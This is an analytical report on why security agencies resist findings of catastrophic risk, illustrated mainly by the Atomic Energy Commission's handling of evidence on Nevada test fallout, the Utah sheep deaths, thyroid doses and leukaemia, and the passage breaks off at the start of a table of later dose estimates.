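# Why security agencies resist scientific findings of catastrophic risk that threaten their missions

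## What counts as resistance, and the rival explanations

Security agencies, the parts of government that build weapons, gather intelligence or prepare for attack, sometimes learn from scientists that their work could cause or worsen a catastrophe. The United States Atomic Energy Commission heard such warnings about radioactive fallout in the 1950s, and the Pentagon heard them about the climatic effects of nuclear war in the 1980s. Governments now hear them about artificial intelligence. An agency may doubt a warning because the study behind it is weak, or block it even though the study is strong. In either case the agency will probably talk about uncertainty and call for more research, so an outsider who hears only its public statements has trouble telling which it is doing.

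An agency's mission is the task that a government funds it to do and that its staff and overseers judge it by. A mission-threatening finding is a scientific result that would give the agency reason to stop, shrink or redesign its own programme if it accepted the result. A study showing that an enemy has better missiles is alarming, but it doesn't usually threaten a missile agency's mission, because it usually helps the agency. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on a national or global scale, usually one that people must estimate with little or no direct experience. Resistance means treating a finding worse than its evidence warrants, whether by suppressing it, delaying it, discrediting it, declining to study it or leaving it unused.

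The word "warrants" means that nobody can call an agency's conduct resistance without first judging how good the science was. Lynn Eden, a Stanford scholar who has studied nuclear war planning, calls taking such a stand a "difficult issue" in *Response to My Critics*. The judgment has to rest on what people could have known at the time. Whether a finding later turns out to be right doesn't settle whether an agency resisted it or honestly doubted it.

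The definition also leaves out motive, because it is easier to establish how officials treated a finding than what they wanted. Bovensiepen and Pelkmans, in *Dynamics of Willful Blindness*, note that the phrase "wilful blindness" contradicts itself if taken literally, since people cannot choose real blindness, only something that is partly pretence. Yet Alvesson and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, describe members of organisations who, for complicated reasons, actively try not to learn about matters that are part of their jobs.

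### Four tests

Four working criteria, devised for this report rather than taken from an established scale, help separate resistance from honest doubt. An agency is more likely to be resisting a finding if it holds unwelcome results to a stricter standard than welcome ones, if its private views differ from its public ones, if it uses its control over data, money or publication against the finding, or if it fails to study the uncertainty it cites.

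Suppose a defence ministry stores old nerve gas in tunnels above a river that supplies drinking water to 40 million people. A university team reports that a moderate earthquake could crack the tunnels, and the ministry objects. What its officials do next could suggest either that they are resisting the finding or that they have another reason to object.

| Test | Conduct that fits honest doubt | Conduct that fits resistance |
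|---|---|---|
| Stricter standard for unwelcome results | Engineers reject the team's computer model because nobody has checked it against a real tunnel collapse. They stop relying on their own unchecked model too. | Engineers reject the team's model on that ground and go on citing their own unchecked model as proof of safety. |
| Private views that differ from public ones | The minister tells parliament that nobody knows the size of the risk. Internal memos give the same answer. | The minister tells parliament that the risk is negligible. A staff estimate from the month before puts it at one in fifty per decade. |
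| Control over data, money or publication | The ministry keeps the tunnel entrances secret but gives its rock measurements to outside geologists. | The ministry classifies the rock measurements after the team's report comes out, or ends the team's grant. |
| Failure to study the cited uncertainty | Officials say that nobody knows how the rock would behave, and they pay for drilling. | Officials say the same thing ten years later, and nobody has drilled. |

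Each of these signs can have an innocent cause. A stricter standard is fair when the unwelcome claim contradicts a large body of earlier evidence. A gloomy memo may record the opinion of one pessimist in an office of forty. The rock measurements might help a saboteur, and drilling might cost more than moving the gas. So timing and selectivity matter. Data that became secret the week after an embarrassing report are more suspicious than data that were always secret, and an agency that fails several tests over the same finding is harder to excuse than one that fails only one.

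The agency's critics can fail some of the tests too. A university team shows the same bias in the opposite direction if it publishes only the computer run that predicts the worst outcome, or if it demands stronger proof from the ministry than from itself.

### Why catastrophic risks are easy to dispute

Insurers can estimate how often houses burn by counting past fires, but there is no comparable record of nuclear wars. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky remarked of defence analysis that if hypotheses about nuclear war were ever tested, the evaluators might not be around to revise them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a similar difficulty outside war, the case of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on. Risk managers routinely have to work with imprecise,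 contested probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgement, and the paper argues that they have no alternative wherever doing nothing is one of the options.

In place of counts, scientists build arguments out of theories, models and calculations, and any of these can fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to a risk estimate. A report gives a probability of catastrophe, r, that holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let f be the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and d the chance of catastrophe if it does. What a decision-maker needs is the overall risk:

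$$\text{overall risk} = (1 - f)\,r + f\,d$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that its argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster given such a flaw, the second half of the formula comes to one in a million. The overall risk is then about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same criticism of a risk estimate for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. One physicist had put the odds that it would create a dangerous black hole below 10<sup>-40</sup>, which is far smaller than the chance that the estimate was wrong.

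Long chains of reasoning make this worse. A safety analysis for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, used about 30 steps to estimate the risk of one kind of planet-destroying accident at less than two in a billion per year of running. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a mistake, the whole argument has about a 0.3 percent chance of being unsound, more than a million times the risk it estimated.

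The formula does not automatically favor people who raise alarms. Doubt about the argument raises a tiny estimate and lowers a very high one, so it weakens both an agency's assurance that disaster is all but impossible and an outsider's claim that disaster is all but certain. But suppose a study finds a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and the agency gives only even odds that the study is sound. The first half of the formula alone still comes to 5 percent. An agency that wants to treat the risk as zero therefore needs evidence of safety, which weaknesses in the study do not provide.

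Errors can also stay hidden for a long time, perhaps for good. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that turned out to supply most of the energy. They found out at once, since the bomb went off. The accelerator in New York, by contrast, ran for five years before the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety case. The case leaned on the fact that the Earth had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. (Their corrected estimate was still reassuring, at less than one in a trillion per year.)

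Years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence of a programme's safety than they seem. If a programme carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, it has about an 82 percent chance of running for twenty years without one, and the officials who called it safe will then look right. If the programme closes because of a warning, nobody learns whether the warning was sound.

Some of this uncertainty can be reduced. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a model against smaller, more common accidents of the same type, having independent groups repeat the calculations, and having one team assess the risk while a second argues that there is danger. An agency that complains of uncertainty can usually do at least one of these, so the fourth test is based on what it did next.

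### Five rival explanations

Scholars and former officials have offered several explanations for why agencies treat findings badly, or seem to. The record should contain different evidence depending on which explanation is correct.

The best known explanation concerns organisational interest. Morton Halperin, who directed policy planning staffs at the State Department, the National Security Council and the Defense Department, wrote with Graham Allison in 1972 that an organisation's health "depends on maintaining influence, fulfilling its missions, and securing the necessary capabilities" (quoted by the website E-International Relations). The core of this interest is what Halperin calls "organizational essence", which officials defend harder than anything else. *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, by Halperin, Clapp and Kanter, describes it as the dominant group's idea of what the organisation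 should be doing and what it needs to do it.

The United States Air Force after 1945 is an example. Its "bomber generals", led by Curtis LeMay, believed that manned bombers decided wars. They held well over half of the service's four-star posts in the early 1960s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Changing of the Guard*. The magazine adds that the nuclear bomber command's single-minded focus made it harder for them to adjust to a growing Soviet threat and to the war in Vietnam, so their attachment to one mission slowed their response to enemies too. None of this need be cynical. *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments* (Gelb and Halperin, 1972), an essay by two former Pentagon officials, lists bureaucrats' own beliefs about what is right among the things they pursue, alongside organisational, personal and domestic political interests.

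In "The Self-Evaluating Organization" (1972), Wildavsky reached a similar conclusion by looking at organisations from the inside. He began by asking why they so rarely examine their own work, which he took to be a failing, and "ended up wondering why they ever do it". Evaluation may show that an activity does not serve its purpose and should end, but organisation ties staff to particular programmes and to the clients who depend on them. A truly self-evaluating body would use its own analysis to alter or abolish its programmes, and someone would have to bear the burden of those changes. The body can split into evaluators and administrators, in which case the burden falls on the lower levels, or it can try to shift the burden to other organisations. Wildavsky meant the argument to cover ordinary public bodies of all kinds, so on his account resistance does not require weapons or secrets.

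Of these explanations, only organisational interest predicts that resistance will grow with the threat to an agency's core mission. If it is right, the same officials should accept a grim finding about a side programme or a rival's programme but fight one about their own central task, even when the same scientists produced both with the same methods. They should welcome alarming findings that justify more of what they already do, and may even exaggerate outside dangers (threat inflation). Their resistance should ease if someone guarantees the agency's budget and role whatever the science shows.

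Another explanation, which assumes less intent, is that agencies neglect findings because of inherited expertise and routine. Past decisions determine whom an agency hires, what its instruments measure and which handbooks its planners use. Staff leave out effects they don't know how to calculate, and the omission then looks like evidence that those effects do not matter. Eden's theory of organisational frames, meaning an organisation's settled ways of defining problems and solutions, is the fullest version of this idea. If this explanation is right, the neglect should begin before anyone sees a threat to the mission. The agency should also overlook knowledge that would have helped it, which would make no sense if it were acting out of self-interest. Internal papers should show little worry and no gap between private and public opinion, because the staff believe what they say. New recruits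 with different training should do more to change the agency's views than a new budget would.

Secrecy can do damage of its own, because classification keeps data from outside scientists who might correct it and keeps many insiders from seeing one another's work. Gelb and Halperin give the example of the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Allen Dulles, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, and his assistant Richard Bissell persuaded President Kennedy to exclude most of the experts in the State Department and the agency by stressing how sensitive the plan was. They left no papers behind for others to analyse. They assured Kennedy that if the landing failed, the invaders could fight on as guerrillas in the nearby mountains. But less than a third of the force had any guerrilla training, and a nearly impassable swamp lay between the beach and the mountains.

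The episode fits more than one explanation, since Dulles and Bissell had an operation to protect and used secrecy to do it. If secrecy is a cause in its own right, the rules should hide reassuring results as well as alarming ones. Mistakes, including those that hurt the agency, should last longest where the fewest people hold clearances, and the agency should correct itself fairly soon after disinterested outsiders see the data.

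An agency may also resist a finding because a president or a minister wants it to. Gelb and Halperin accept that a puzzling decision sometimes comes straight from the president, who thinks it right or sees no choice. They also explain that the written record may show little of this because officials follow an unwritten rule against discussing domestic politics when the subject is war and peace. At a White House meeting in May 1948 on whether to recognise Israel, the secretary of state, George Marshall, objected that the question was not a political one and that only politics could explain the presence of Clark Clifford, the president's counsel. President Truman and Dean Acheson, who later became his secretary of state, both denied in their memoirs that domestic politics had affected the decision, but Gelb and Halperin do not believe them. A lack of recorded political pressure in an agency's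 files is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

If pressure from above explains an agency's position, that position should shift when the leader changes, or changes course, while the agency's staff, budget and data stay the same. Agencies with no programme at stake should adopt the same position in the same month. Career scientists may privately disagree with their own agency's public position, even where the finding would not have harmed the agency.

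The remaining explanation is that the agency was right to be sceptical. Its defenders can cite the error rate in published science. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones, and they treat retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws. They also warn that people who want a particular answer tend to build models that give it, whether they are protesters who expect danger or advocates who expect safety. Outsiders can also misread a field. The physicist Zimmerman (2005), reviewing Eden's book *Whole World on Fire*, observes that a newcomer may "discover" something specialists have long known under another name and, if the subject is politically sensitive, conclude that somebody hid it.

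A more philosophical objection is that huge stakes can make any claim look urgent. If tiny probabilities count whenever the imagined disaster is big enough, almost any activity becomes unacceptable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses this objection, known as "Pascal's mugging", and suggests that something like it may have been behind NASA managers' disdain for engineers' warnings about *Challenger*. The objection is much stronger when the claimed probability is one in a trillion than when it is one in fifty.

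Of the five accounts, only justified scepticism predicts that the agency will pass all four tests. The agency should identify particular defects, and independent scientists with nothing at stake should identify the same ones. As the evidence improves, the estimate should move in the direction the agency predicted, or the agency should concede.

### How an organisation keeps a finding out

The anthropologist Steve Rayner was more interested in the methods of avoidance than in its causes. In *Uncomfortable knowledge* (2012) he argues that people and institutions have to simplify the world before they can act in it, and that this leads them to exclude "uncomfortable knowledge", meaning whatever contradicts the simplified version. Breakthrough Journal's *Uncomfortable Knowledge*, an introduction to an issue in his memory, gives another name he used, "unknown knowns", for things that people know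 and pretend not to. Rayner held that some of this exclusion is unavoidable; an agency that kept every known fact in view would never finish a plan.

He described four strategies, which the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg summarises in order of increasing sophistication in *How Planners Deal with Uncomfortable Knowledge* (2013). The ministry with the nerve gas could use any of them:

- Denial is a refusal to acknowledge the information or engage with it. The ministry sends the geologists' report back unopened and tells reporters that it knows of no such study.
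- Dismissal admits that the information exists and rejects it as faulty or irrelevant. An official reads the summary, writes "academics, no tunnel experience" across the top and files it.
- Diversion creates an activity that draws attention elsewhere. The ministry announces a two-year review of the lorries that carry the gas, about which nobody had complained.
- Displacement replaces the problem with a representation of the problem, and manages that. The ministry builds a tunnel safety index out of the number of inspections its staff complete, and reports every quarter that the index has risen. The rock is as it was.

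Displacement is the hardest of these to detect with the four tests, because the officials may believe in their index, publish it in full and spend substantial money on it. To detect the substitution, an inspector would have to ask whether the index would change if the rock cracked.

Flyvbjerg applied the scheme to a case from his own career, outside defence. He and two co-authors had studied 258 transport projects worth 90 billion dollars and concluded that promoters systematically understated the costs, in their view by lying. The American Planning Association, whose journal had accepted the paper, drew up an ambitious publicity plan and then abruptly dropped it. Its press officer explained that the coverage might put planners "among the guilty". The association later posted a comment that called the article "technical" and warned readers against being "overly analytical". Flyvbjerg classes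 the cancelled publicity as denial and the comment as diversion. He was a party to the dispute, and both labels are open to argument. The association's journal did publish the study, which counts against calling its response denial, and the comment played down the study's importance, which fits dismissal at least as well as diversion. The press officer later said that the article was newsworthy enough not to need the association's help. Flyvbjerg replies that the association told him something different at the time, and that he began his own publicity effort in the United States only after it had dropped its plan.

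## The Atomic Energy Commission and fallout from the Nevada tests

Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of America's nuclear weapons, exploded about a hundred bombs in the open air at a site in the Nevada desert. The prevailing wind blew towards Utah, where ranchers grazed sheep on open range and most families in the south-west of the state drank milk from their own cows or a neighbour's.

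The Atomic Energy Commission ran the tests and decided whether they were safe. This arrangement, in which one body must both promote an activity and judge its safety, is called a dual mandate. In *Allen v. United States*, an appeal court's ruling on lawsuits by people who had lived downwind, Logan (1987) explained that Congress authorised the Commission to carry out weapons experiments and told it to protect public health in whatever way it thought fit. The Commission appointed a manager for each series of tests, who delegated radiation safety to another officer. From 1954 the Public Health Service, a separate federal agency, measured radiation around the site, but under an agreement with the Commission. The Commission's own laboratories did much of the research on fallout.

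### How fallout reaches a child's thyroid

A nuclear explosion produces iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Fallout deposits it on pasture, cows eat the grass, and some of the iodine passes into their milk. The thyroid, a gland in the neck, needs iodine and absorbs the radioactive form as readily as the ordinary one. Infants drink more milk than adults, and the same amount of iodine gives an infant's thyroid roughly ten times the dose because the gland weighs about 2 grams, compared with about 20 in an adult.

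Harold Knapp, a scientist in the Commission's Fallout Studies Branch, turned this into arithmetic. Knapp (1963), in *Observed Relations Between the Deposition Level of Fresh Fission Products*, gave the thyroid dose in rads (a measure of the energy that radiation leaves in tissue) as

$$\text{dose} = 1.71 \times 10^{-4} \; \frac{L \, T f \, I_0}{M}$$

Here L is the litres of milk a person drinks each day, T is the number of days the iodine in the milk takes to fall by half, f is the fraction of swallowed iodine that reaches the thyroid, M is the weight of the thyroid in grams, and I<sub>0</sub> is a notional starting level of iodine in the milk, in picocuries per litre. For a baby who drinks a litre a day, with T at 5 days, f at 0.3, M at 2 grams and I<sub>0</sub> at 267,000 picocuries per litre, the thyroid receives about 34 rad.

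Knapp calculated that a child's thyroid could receive 50 to 250 times as much radiation from milk as from fallout on the ground. For most of the 1950s, the Commission's data came from ground readings, which would have made the danger look much smaller.

The Atomic Energy Commission had reasons to check milk for radioactive iodine. *Let Them Drink Milk* (Ortmeyer and Makhijani, 1997), an article by two members of a group critical of the nuclear weapons industry, lists several. In 1955 scientists told a United Nations conference that the permitted level of iodine-131 in air was ten thousand times too high for grazing animals. In 1957, after a fire at the Windscale nuclear plant in England, officials ordered farmers across 200 square miles to throw their milk away. The Public Health Service had sampled milk in St. George, Utah, in 1953, but it used a carton from a shop, and few local families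 bought their milk that way. A monitor later recalled that the laboratory treated samples with an acid that removed the iodine before anyone could measure it. The Commission sent fallout forecasts to makers of photographic film, because small traces of radiation fog film, but sent nothing similar to dairies.

Some of the gap in the data looks like the result of routine, since staff measured what their instruments and handbooks were designed for. But according to an opinion published alongside Logan's, the judge who tried the downwind residents' claims found that officials had decided against testing milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern". If that is right, at least part of the gap was deliberate.

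### The sheep

In the spring of 1953, ranchers were grazing 11,710 sheep on open country from 40 miles north to 160 miles east of the test site. By the end of the summer, 1,420 lambing ewes and 2,970 new lambs had died. Two explosions, Nancy (24 March) and Harry (19 May), had dropped the most fallout on the range. These figures come from *Bulloch v. United States* (Christensen, 1982), a ruling by a federal judge who heard the ranchers' case twice, 26 years apart.

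Government veterinarians arrived in June, after the carcasses were gone, so they examined survivors with similar symptoms. Robert Veenstra, an army veterinarian, and Robert Thompsett, who ran an animal hospital at Los Alamos under contract to the Commission, both concluded that radiation had contributed to the deaths. The Commission then paid for further studies at three of its own laboratories and announced in January 1954 that radioactivity was "not responsible". The ranchers sued in 1955 but lost in 1956 because nearly all the experts testified against them and two of the three who had first blamed radiation appeared to have changed their minds.

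Congressional hearings in 1979 brought out papers that the judge, Sherman Christensen, had not seen. One was a report on experiments at Hanford, the Commission's plutonium works in Washington State, where Leo Bustad had been feeding radioactive iodine to sheep. Of nine lambs born to one group of ewes, four were stillborn and the other five weighed about 2 kilograms on average, compared with more than 4 in other groups. Their mothers had too little milk. A veterinarian who visited the Utah ranches had also described most lambs as born dead and about half the normal size, and the ewes as having hardly any milk. Yet in his comparison of the Hanford and Utah sheep, which the government did give to the court, Bustad mentioned the lamb report only in the references and concluded that the Utah sheep showed none of the damage seen in the experiments.

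Christensen also found that the Commission had been much too sure of its radiation figures. Its witnesses testified that no sheep could have received more than 5 roentgens (a measure of radiation in air). A November 1953 staff report gave the same figure but also contained readings that, in his view, pointed to 30 to 100 roentgens. The report quoted measurements from the sheep's backs without mentioning that they were taken 26 days after the fallout.

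Bernard Trum, an army veterinarian who helped prepare the government's defence, sent Thompsett a "model letter" withdrawing Thompsett's original opinion, which Thompsett signed with minor changes. Trum also wrote to Veenstra that he would not like to go into the case "divided within our own Corps", and visited him for three hours. When the ranchers' lawyers asked in writing whether anyone involved in the investigation had disagreed with the report, the government answered that it knew of nobody who "now" disagreed, although Veenstra still did.

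Christensen ruled that government representatives had committed fraud upon the court, meaning deception that corrupts the judicial process, and ordered a new trial. He found no high-level conspiracy and no motive of personal gain. He thought the people responsible wanted to keep the tests going without interference from lawsuits. His account closely fits the explanation based on organisational interest.

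In 1985 the full appeal court reversed the ruling by five votes to two. Seth (1985), in *Bulloch v. United States*, wrote for the majority that the ranchers had held the veterinarians' conflicting reports before the first trial and could have questioned the veterinarians about them. The Hanford data, he wrote, had been public since 1953. (Christensen had found that Bustad did not publish the full lamb results until 1957.) Those accused of applying or yielding to pressure had testified that there was none. The two dissenters answered that an appeal court should not prefer one set of witnesses to another when the trial judge had watched them all testify. They also thought it irrelevant whether diligent ranchers could have found a report listed in a footnote, because the question was whether officials had tried to make it hard to find.

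No finding of fraud therefore stands in law, and the 1982 ruling should not be cited as one. The four tests, though, address a different question from the one before the appeal court. Nobody disputed the wording of the government's answer or the existence of the model letter, and both show that officials presented unanimity when they knew of disagreement. The treatment of the lamb report is a weaker example of control over data, because a persistent reader could have traced the report.

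The scientific case for the Commission was also better than the scandal suggests. Bustad's ewes had eaten radioactive iodine every day, in one group for 450 days, whereas fallout came in bursts. Experts found the thyroids of the Utah ewes normal. The weather had been unusually cold and the range poor, and the losses began before the Harry test. But the investigators had seen only survivors, and fallout is so patchy that it might reach one part of a herd and miss another. Two reconstructions in the early 1980s, by scientists at Livermore and Battelle, supported low doses. Knapp, in a reconstruction he wrote in his spare time, attributed the deaths to fallout. The cause remains disputed, so "not responsible" was too strong a conclusion in January 1954.

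### Knapp's estimate for St. George

Commission staff were privately discussing children's thyroid doses by 24 October 1962. On that day Charles Dunham, head of the Commission's biology and medicine division, wrote to Harold Knapp about average and above-average doses from weapons tests, in a memorandum that was for official use only (Dunham, 1962).

The following March Knapp estimated that an infant in St. George who drank local milk had received 76 to 380 rad to the thyroid from Harry alone. Nobody had measured iodine in the milk, so he worked from ground readings. Monitors had recorded 16 milliroentgens an hour in the pastures that supplied the town 36 hours after the explosion, which he adjusted to 27 at 24 hours. Tests in 1962 had given him both ground and milk readings, and from these he calculated that each milliroentgen an hour at 24 hours corresponded to 25,000 to 100,000 picocuries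 of iodine per litre of milk. (His printed conversion factors actually give about 97 to 486 rad. The published range matches a ground reading of 21 rather than 27, so there seems to be a slip in the arithmetic, though it changes little.) Many accounts instead quote 120 to 440 rad, from his revised version of June 1963.

The Commission's Division of Operational Safety responded quickly. Its deputy director, Gordon Dunning, had himself estimated the fallout doses around the test site. *Gordon M. Dunning memorandum to Nathan H. Woodruff, June 14, 1963* (Dunning 1963) contains 18 pages of comments on the revised paper. Woodruff, his superior, first forwarded only the technical comments. Three days later he sent the whole memorandum and endorsed all of it in *Comments on "Iodine-131 in Fresh Milk and Human Thyroids"* (Woodruff 1963). Knapp (1963), who had moved to the Institute for Defense Analyses,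 replied on 27 June and copied his answer to a special review committee of five scientists.

Ortmeyer and Makhijani write that the Commission tried to suppress the paper. The Commission eventually published it, with a warning from the review committee that readers should treat its specific conclusions with "considerable reservation". There were good grounds for the warning, because Knapp had applied measurements from 1962 to a different bomb exploded nine years earlier, using a single ground reading, and the top of his range was five times the bottom. A sceptical reviewer with no stake in the tests could have given the same warning.

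The Commission's handling of the uncertainty is harder to defend. It had not taken the milk readings that would have settled the matter, and its monitoring in 1962 still missed a great deal. After a test called Small Boy, the official monitors' highest milk reading was 9,000 picocuries per litre. Knapp found evidence that milk in some rural areas east of Salt Lake City had reached 200,000, perhaps more. He made reasonable requests for aerial surveys, portable detectors for milk, and a list of every family cow and dairy herd within 150 miles of the site.

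After Robert Pendleton, a University of Utah biologist, found high levels of radioactive iodine in the state's milk in 1962, the state health department advised farmers to move cows onto stored feed and divert contaminated milk from the fresh market (Mays 1966). But that September the Federal Radiation Council, whose members included the Commission's chairman and the secretary of defense, held that its own guide levels should not apply to fallout without further study, because even exposures many times higher would not produce a detectable increase in disease. That may well have been true, but a real increase can be too small to detect, especially in thinly populated country. The same problem came up again three years later.

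### Weiss's leukaemia count and the thyroid survey

Edward Weiss of the Public Health Service had been collecting death certificates from Washington and Iron counties in south-western Utah, home to about 20,000 people. In *Leukemia Mortality in Southwestern Utah* (1965), he counted 28 leukaemia deaths between 1950 and 1964, compared with the 19.21 expected from national death rates for white Americans of the same age and sex.

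How surprising is that? The usual model for counts of rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. With 19.21 deaths expected, the chance of seeing 28 or more is

$$P(X \ge 28) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{27} \frac{e^{-19.21}\,19.21^{k}}{k!} \approx 0.035$$

or about 3.5 percent. Three of the 28 diagnoses were doubtful. Without them the count is 25, and the chance of 25 or more is about 12 percent, which most statisticians would not find remarkable.

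Weiss was more interested in timing. Six people died in 1959, and he calculated that the probability of six or more deaths in a year was below 2 percent. That figure applies to a single year chosen in advance. The probability that at least one of fifteen years would have that many deaths is about 22 percent.

Weiss's tables contain evidence both for and against a link to fallout. Three of the 28 people fell ill before the first Nevada test. Counting from 1953, the year of the heaviest fallout, there were 24 deaths against about 15 expected, with a probability of 2.5 percent. Acute lymphatic leukaemia, which radiation can cause and which mostly strikes children, killed six people, where about two deaths were expected from Brooklyn's rates, the best he could find by type. But chronic lymphatic leukaemia, which researchers have generally not linked to radiation, killed eight, where fewer than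 five were expected. Weiss concluded that nothing beyond long residence in the area connected the cluster of 1959 and 1960 with fallout.

The paper reached the Commission in August 1965, when the Public Health Service was also planning to examine the teeth, eyes and thyroids of schoolchildren in Washington County. In *PHS Studies in Utah*, a memorandum to the assistant general manager, Dwight Ink, Dunning (1965) wrote that he had found so many errors in the plan for the children that he had discussed with Dunham what to do. They had concluded that "it might do more harm than good to the Commission" to try to stop the Public Health Service. He now suggested setting out the errors more formally, in the hope of "averting a potential fallout scare".

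The memorandum is damning on its own, because its objection to stopping another agency's research is that the attempt might hurt the Commission. But in an attached letter, drafted in June and never sent, Dunning supported the thyroid examinations. He doubted that so small a population could give a definite answer but thought the study should go ahead anyway, partly because of public allegations about thyroid cancer. He objected to the dental and genetic work, which he saw as ordinary research "flying under the banner of fallout". He had a point, since the plan included tests of whether children could taste a bitter chemical and smell certain odours.

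On 1 September the White House science adviser's office asked what the government would owe if the survey found children whom radiation might have harmed. The two agencies met the next day, with lawyers. Hardy (1965), in *Meeting of PHS-AEC representatives re Utah study*, recorded that Dunning attacked the leukaemia paper's scientific validity and that the Commission would suggest wording changes to the paper and the press release. Ink (1965) put a draft letter before the Commissioners on 7 September, and the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) wrote to the surgeon general, Luther Terry, later that month. The Commission assured him that it favoured studies in southern Utah, but said its scientists had serious reservations about whether these ones would produce "unequivocal data". It also asked how much leukaemia rates in other groups of about 20,000 people differed from the national average.

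That was the right question. The United States then had over 190 million people, enough for more than 9,000 groups the size of the one in Utah. By chance alone, over 300 of them would show an excess as unlikely as Utah's. Anyone who searched the whole country for high counts and then looked for a nearby cause would find one somewhere.

The Public Health Service, however, had chosen these counties because they held the nearest fair-sized towns in the path of the debris. That makes Weiss's 3.5 percent result more interesting than the same result from a search of the whole country. A study this small can also miss a real effect. If fallout had raised the leukaemia rate in the two counties by 50 percent, such a study would have found 28 or more deaths only a little over half the time.

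The Commission had not always asked for unequivocal data. In 1954 it ruled out radiation as a cause of the sheep deaths on evidence from a few survivors and a handful of experiments. In 1965 it questioned the value of studying children at all because the answer might be unclear. The contrast between these positions is the best evidence in the affair that the Commission held unwelcome results to a stricter standard.

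It is less clear whether the Commission changed what Weiss wrote. In August Dunning had complained of "unwarranted conclusions". The version dated 14 September, after the Commission had commented, contains no bold conclusions, but Weiss may have decided against them himself. The paper stayed unpublished until the investigations of 1979. The Public Health Service had said at the meeting that it could supply whatever data it had for the comparison figures the Commission requested. Both agencies had identified the uncertainty and knew how to reduce it, and the obvious next step would have been to publish the count with those figures.

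The survey of children went ahead in the second half of September. Three doctors examined each of about 2,200 children in Washington County and, for comparison, about 1,400 in Graham County, Arizona. At least two of the three felt lumps in the thyroids of 40 Utah children (1.8 percent) and 8 Arizona children (0.6 percent). When all six doctors examined the 40 Utah children again, they agreed on only 18. They had not yet re-examined the Arizona children.

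On 4 October Donald Chadwick, who ran the Public Health Service's radiological health division, reported this to the surgeon general. The parents knew only that their children needed more tests. In his memorandum, *Thyroid abnormalities revealed by field study of Utah and Arizona students*, Chadwick warned that exaggerated press accounts could hamper the nuclear testing programme and that any real or apparent attempt to "cover up" the results would greatly damage the government's reputation. He set out three options: refuse to answer questions, answer them only when asked, or issue a statement without waiting for questions. He recommended issuing a statement after "customary clearance" with the Commission and the White House, which had required his division to clear every news release on fallout since 1962.

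Chadwick's job was health, and his agency had no weapons program to protect, yet he too considered the effect on testing. He thought the president should decide how to release any finding of harm. Pressure from above explains this better than the Commission's own interest does. Chadwick differed from Dunning in the advice he gave.

### Gofman and Tamplin

By the late 1960s the Commission had moved its tests underground, and the argument had shifted to how much radiation the public could safely receive from any source, including nuclear power stations. This time the challenge came from inside the Commission's weapons laboratory in Livermore, California. John Gofman, a physician and chemist who had sat on the committee that reviewed Knapp's paper, had started a biomedical research programme there, and Arthur Tamplin worked with him. In 1966 Tamplin and a colleague had estimated that the tests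 of 1952 to 1955 gave infants in St. George a thyroid dose of 120 rad, well within Knapp's range.

In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout had killed about 400,000 American infants and unborn children. Tamplin checked the argument and concluded that the number was at most about 4,000. Commission officials welcomed the refutation but urged him to leave his own estimate out of the article he was writing for general readers and publish it separately in a technical journal. He refused. The officials' request is unusually clear evidence of institutional preference rather than scientific doubt, because the estimate they wanted kept from general readers came from the same analysis as the refutation they welcomed.

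That October Gofman and Tamplin calculated that if everyone in the country received the official limit for the general population, an average of 0.17 rad a year, about 16,000 more people would die of cancer each year. Their calculation used the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is safe. They soon doubled the figure, and they wanted the limit cut to a tenth. The Commission correctly replied that the public's exposure was far below the limit, and headlines that presented the calculation as a forecast of actual deaths were wrong. But low exposure was a poor reason to keep the limit, since nobody needed it to be that high.

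Livermore then took away most of Tamplin's staff, and Gofman left in 1973 after losing funding for his chromosome research. Both men called this retaliation, which the Commission and the laboratory denied. A laboratory may have honest reasons to cut a programme, but the timing is evidence against the denials. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that exposure at the limit would cause 3,000 to 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000, and called the limit unnecessarily high. By the committee's estimate, Gofman and Tamplin's later figure was several times too large, but their main recommendation was sound. By then the Commission had already proposed far tighter limits on power reactor emissions than the ones the two men had attacked.

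### What later studies found

In August 1980 a House subcommittee published *The Forgotten Guinea Pigs*, its report on the 1979 hearings. It concluded that fallout had "more likely than not" killed the sheep and that the Commission had knowingly disregarded evidence of this, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests*. It also blamed the dual mandate. Because the Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear energy, its decisions had favoured the testing programme over safety, and the conflict had outlived the Commission itself, which Congress broke up in 1974. Cibola Citizen's *Requiem for RECA* quotes the subcommittee's complaint that the successor agencies still controlled the money for radiation health research, which left at least an appearance of bias. (That research moved to the health department in 1990.)

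Some of the report's medical evidence did not fully support its conclusions. The report cited a fourfold rise in thyroid cancer in Utah between 1948 and 1962, but doctors could also have found more cases because they were looking harder for the disease. Seth objected that the hearings had presented only the complainants' side.

The National Cancer Institute supplied much better dose estimates in 1997, after nearly 14 years of work on a study that Congress had ordered.

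| Estimate | Whom it covers | Thyroid dose (rad) |
|---|---|---|
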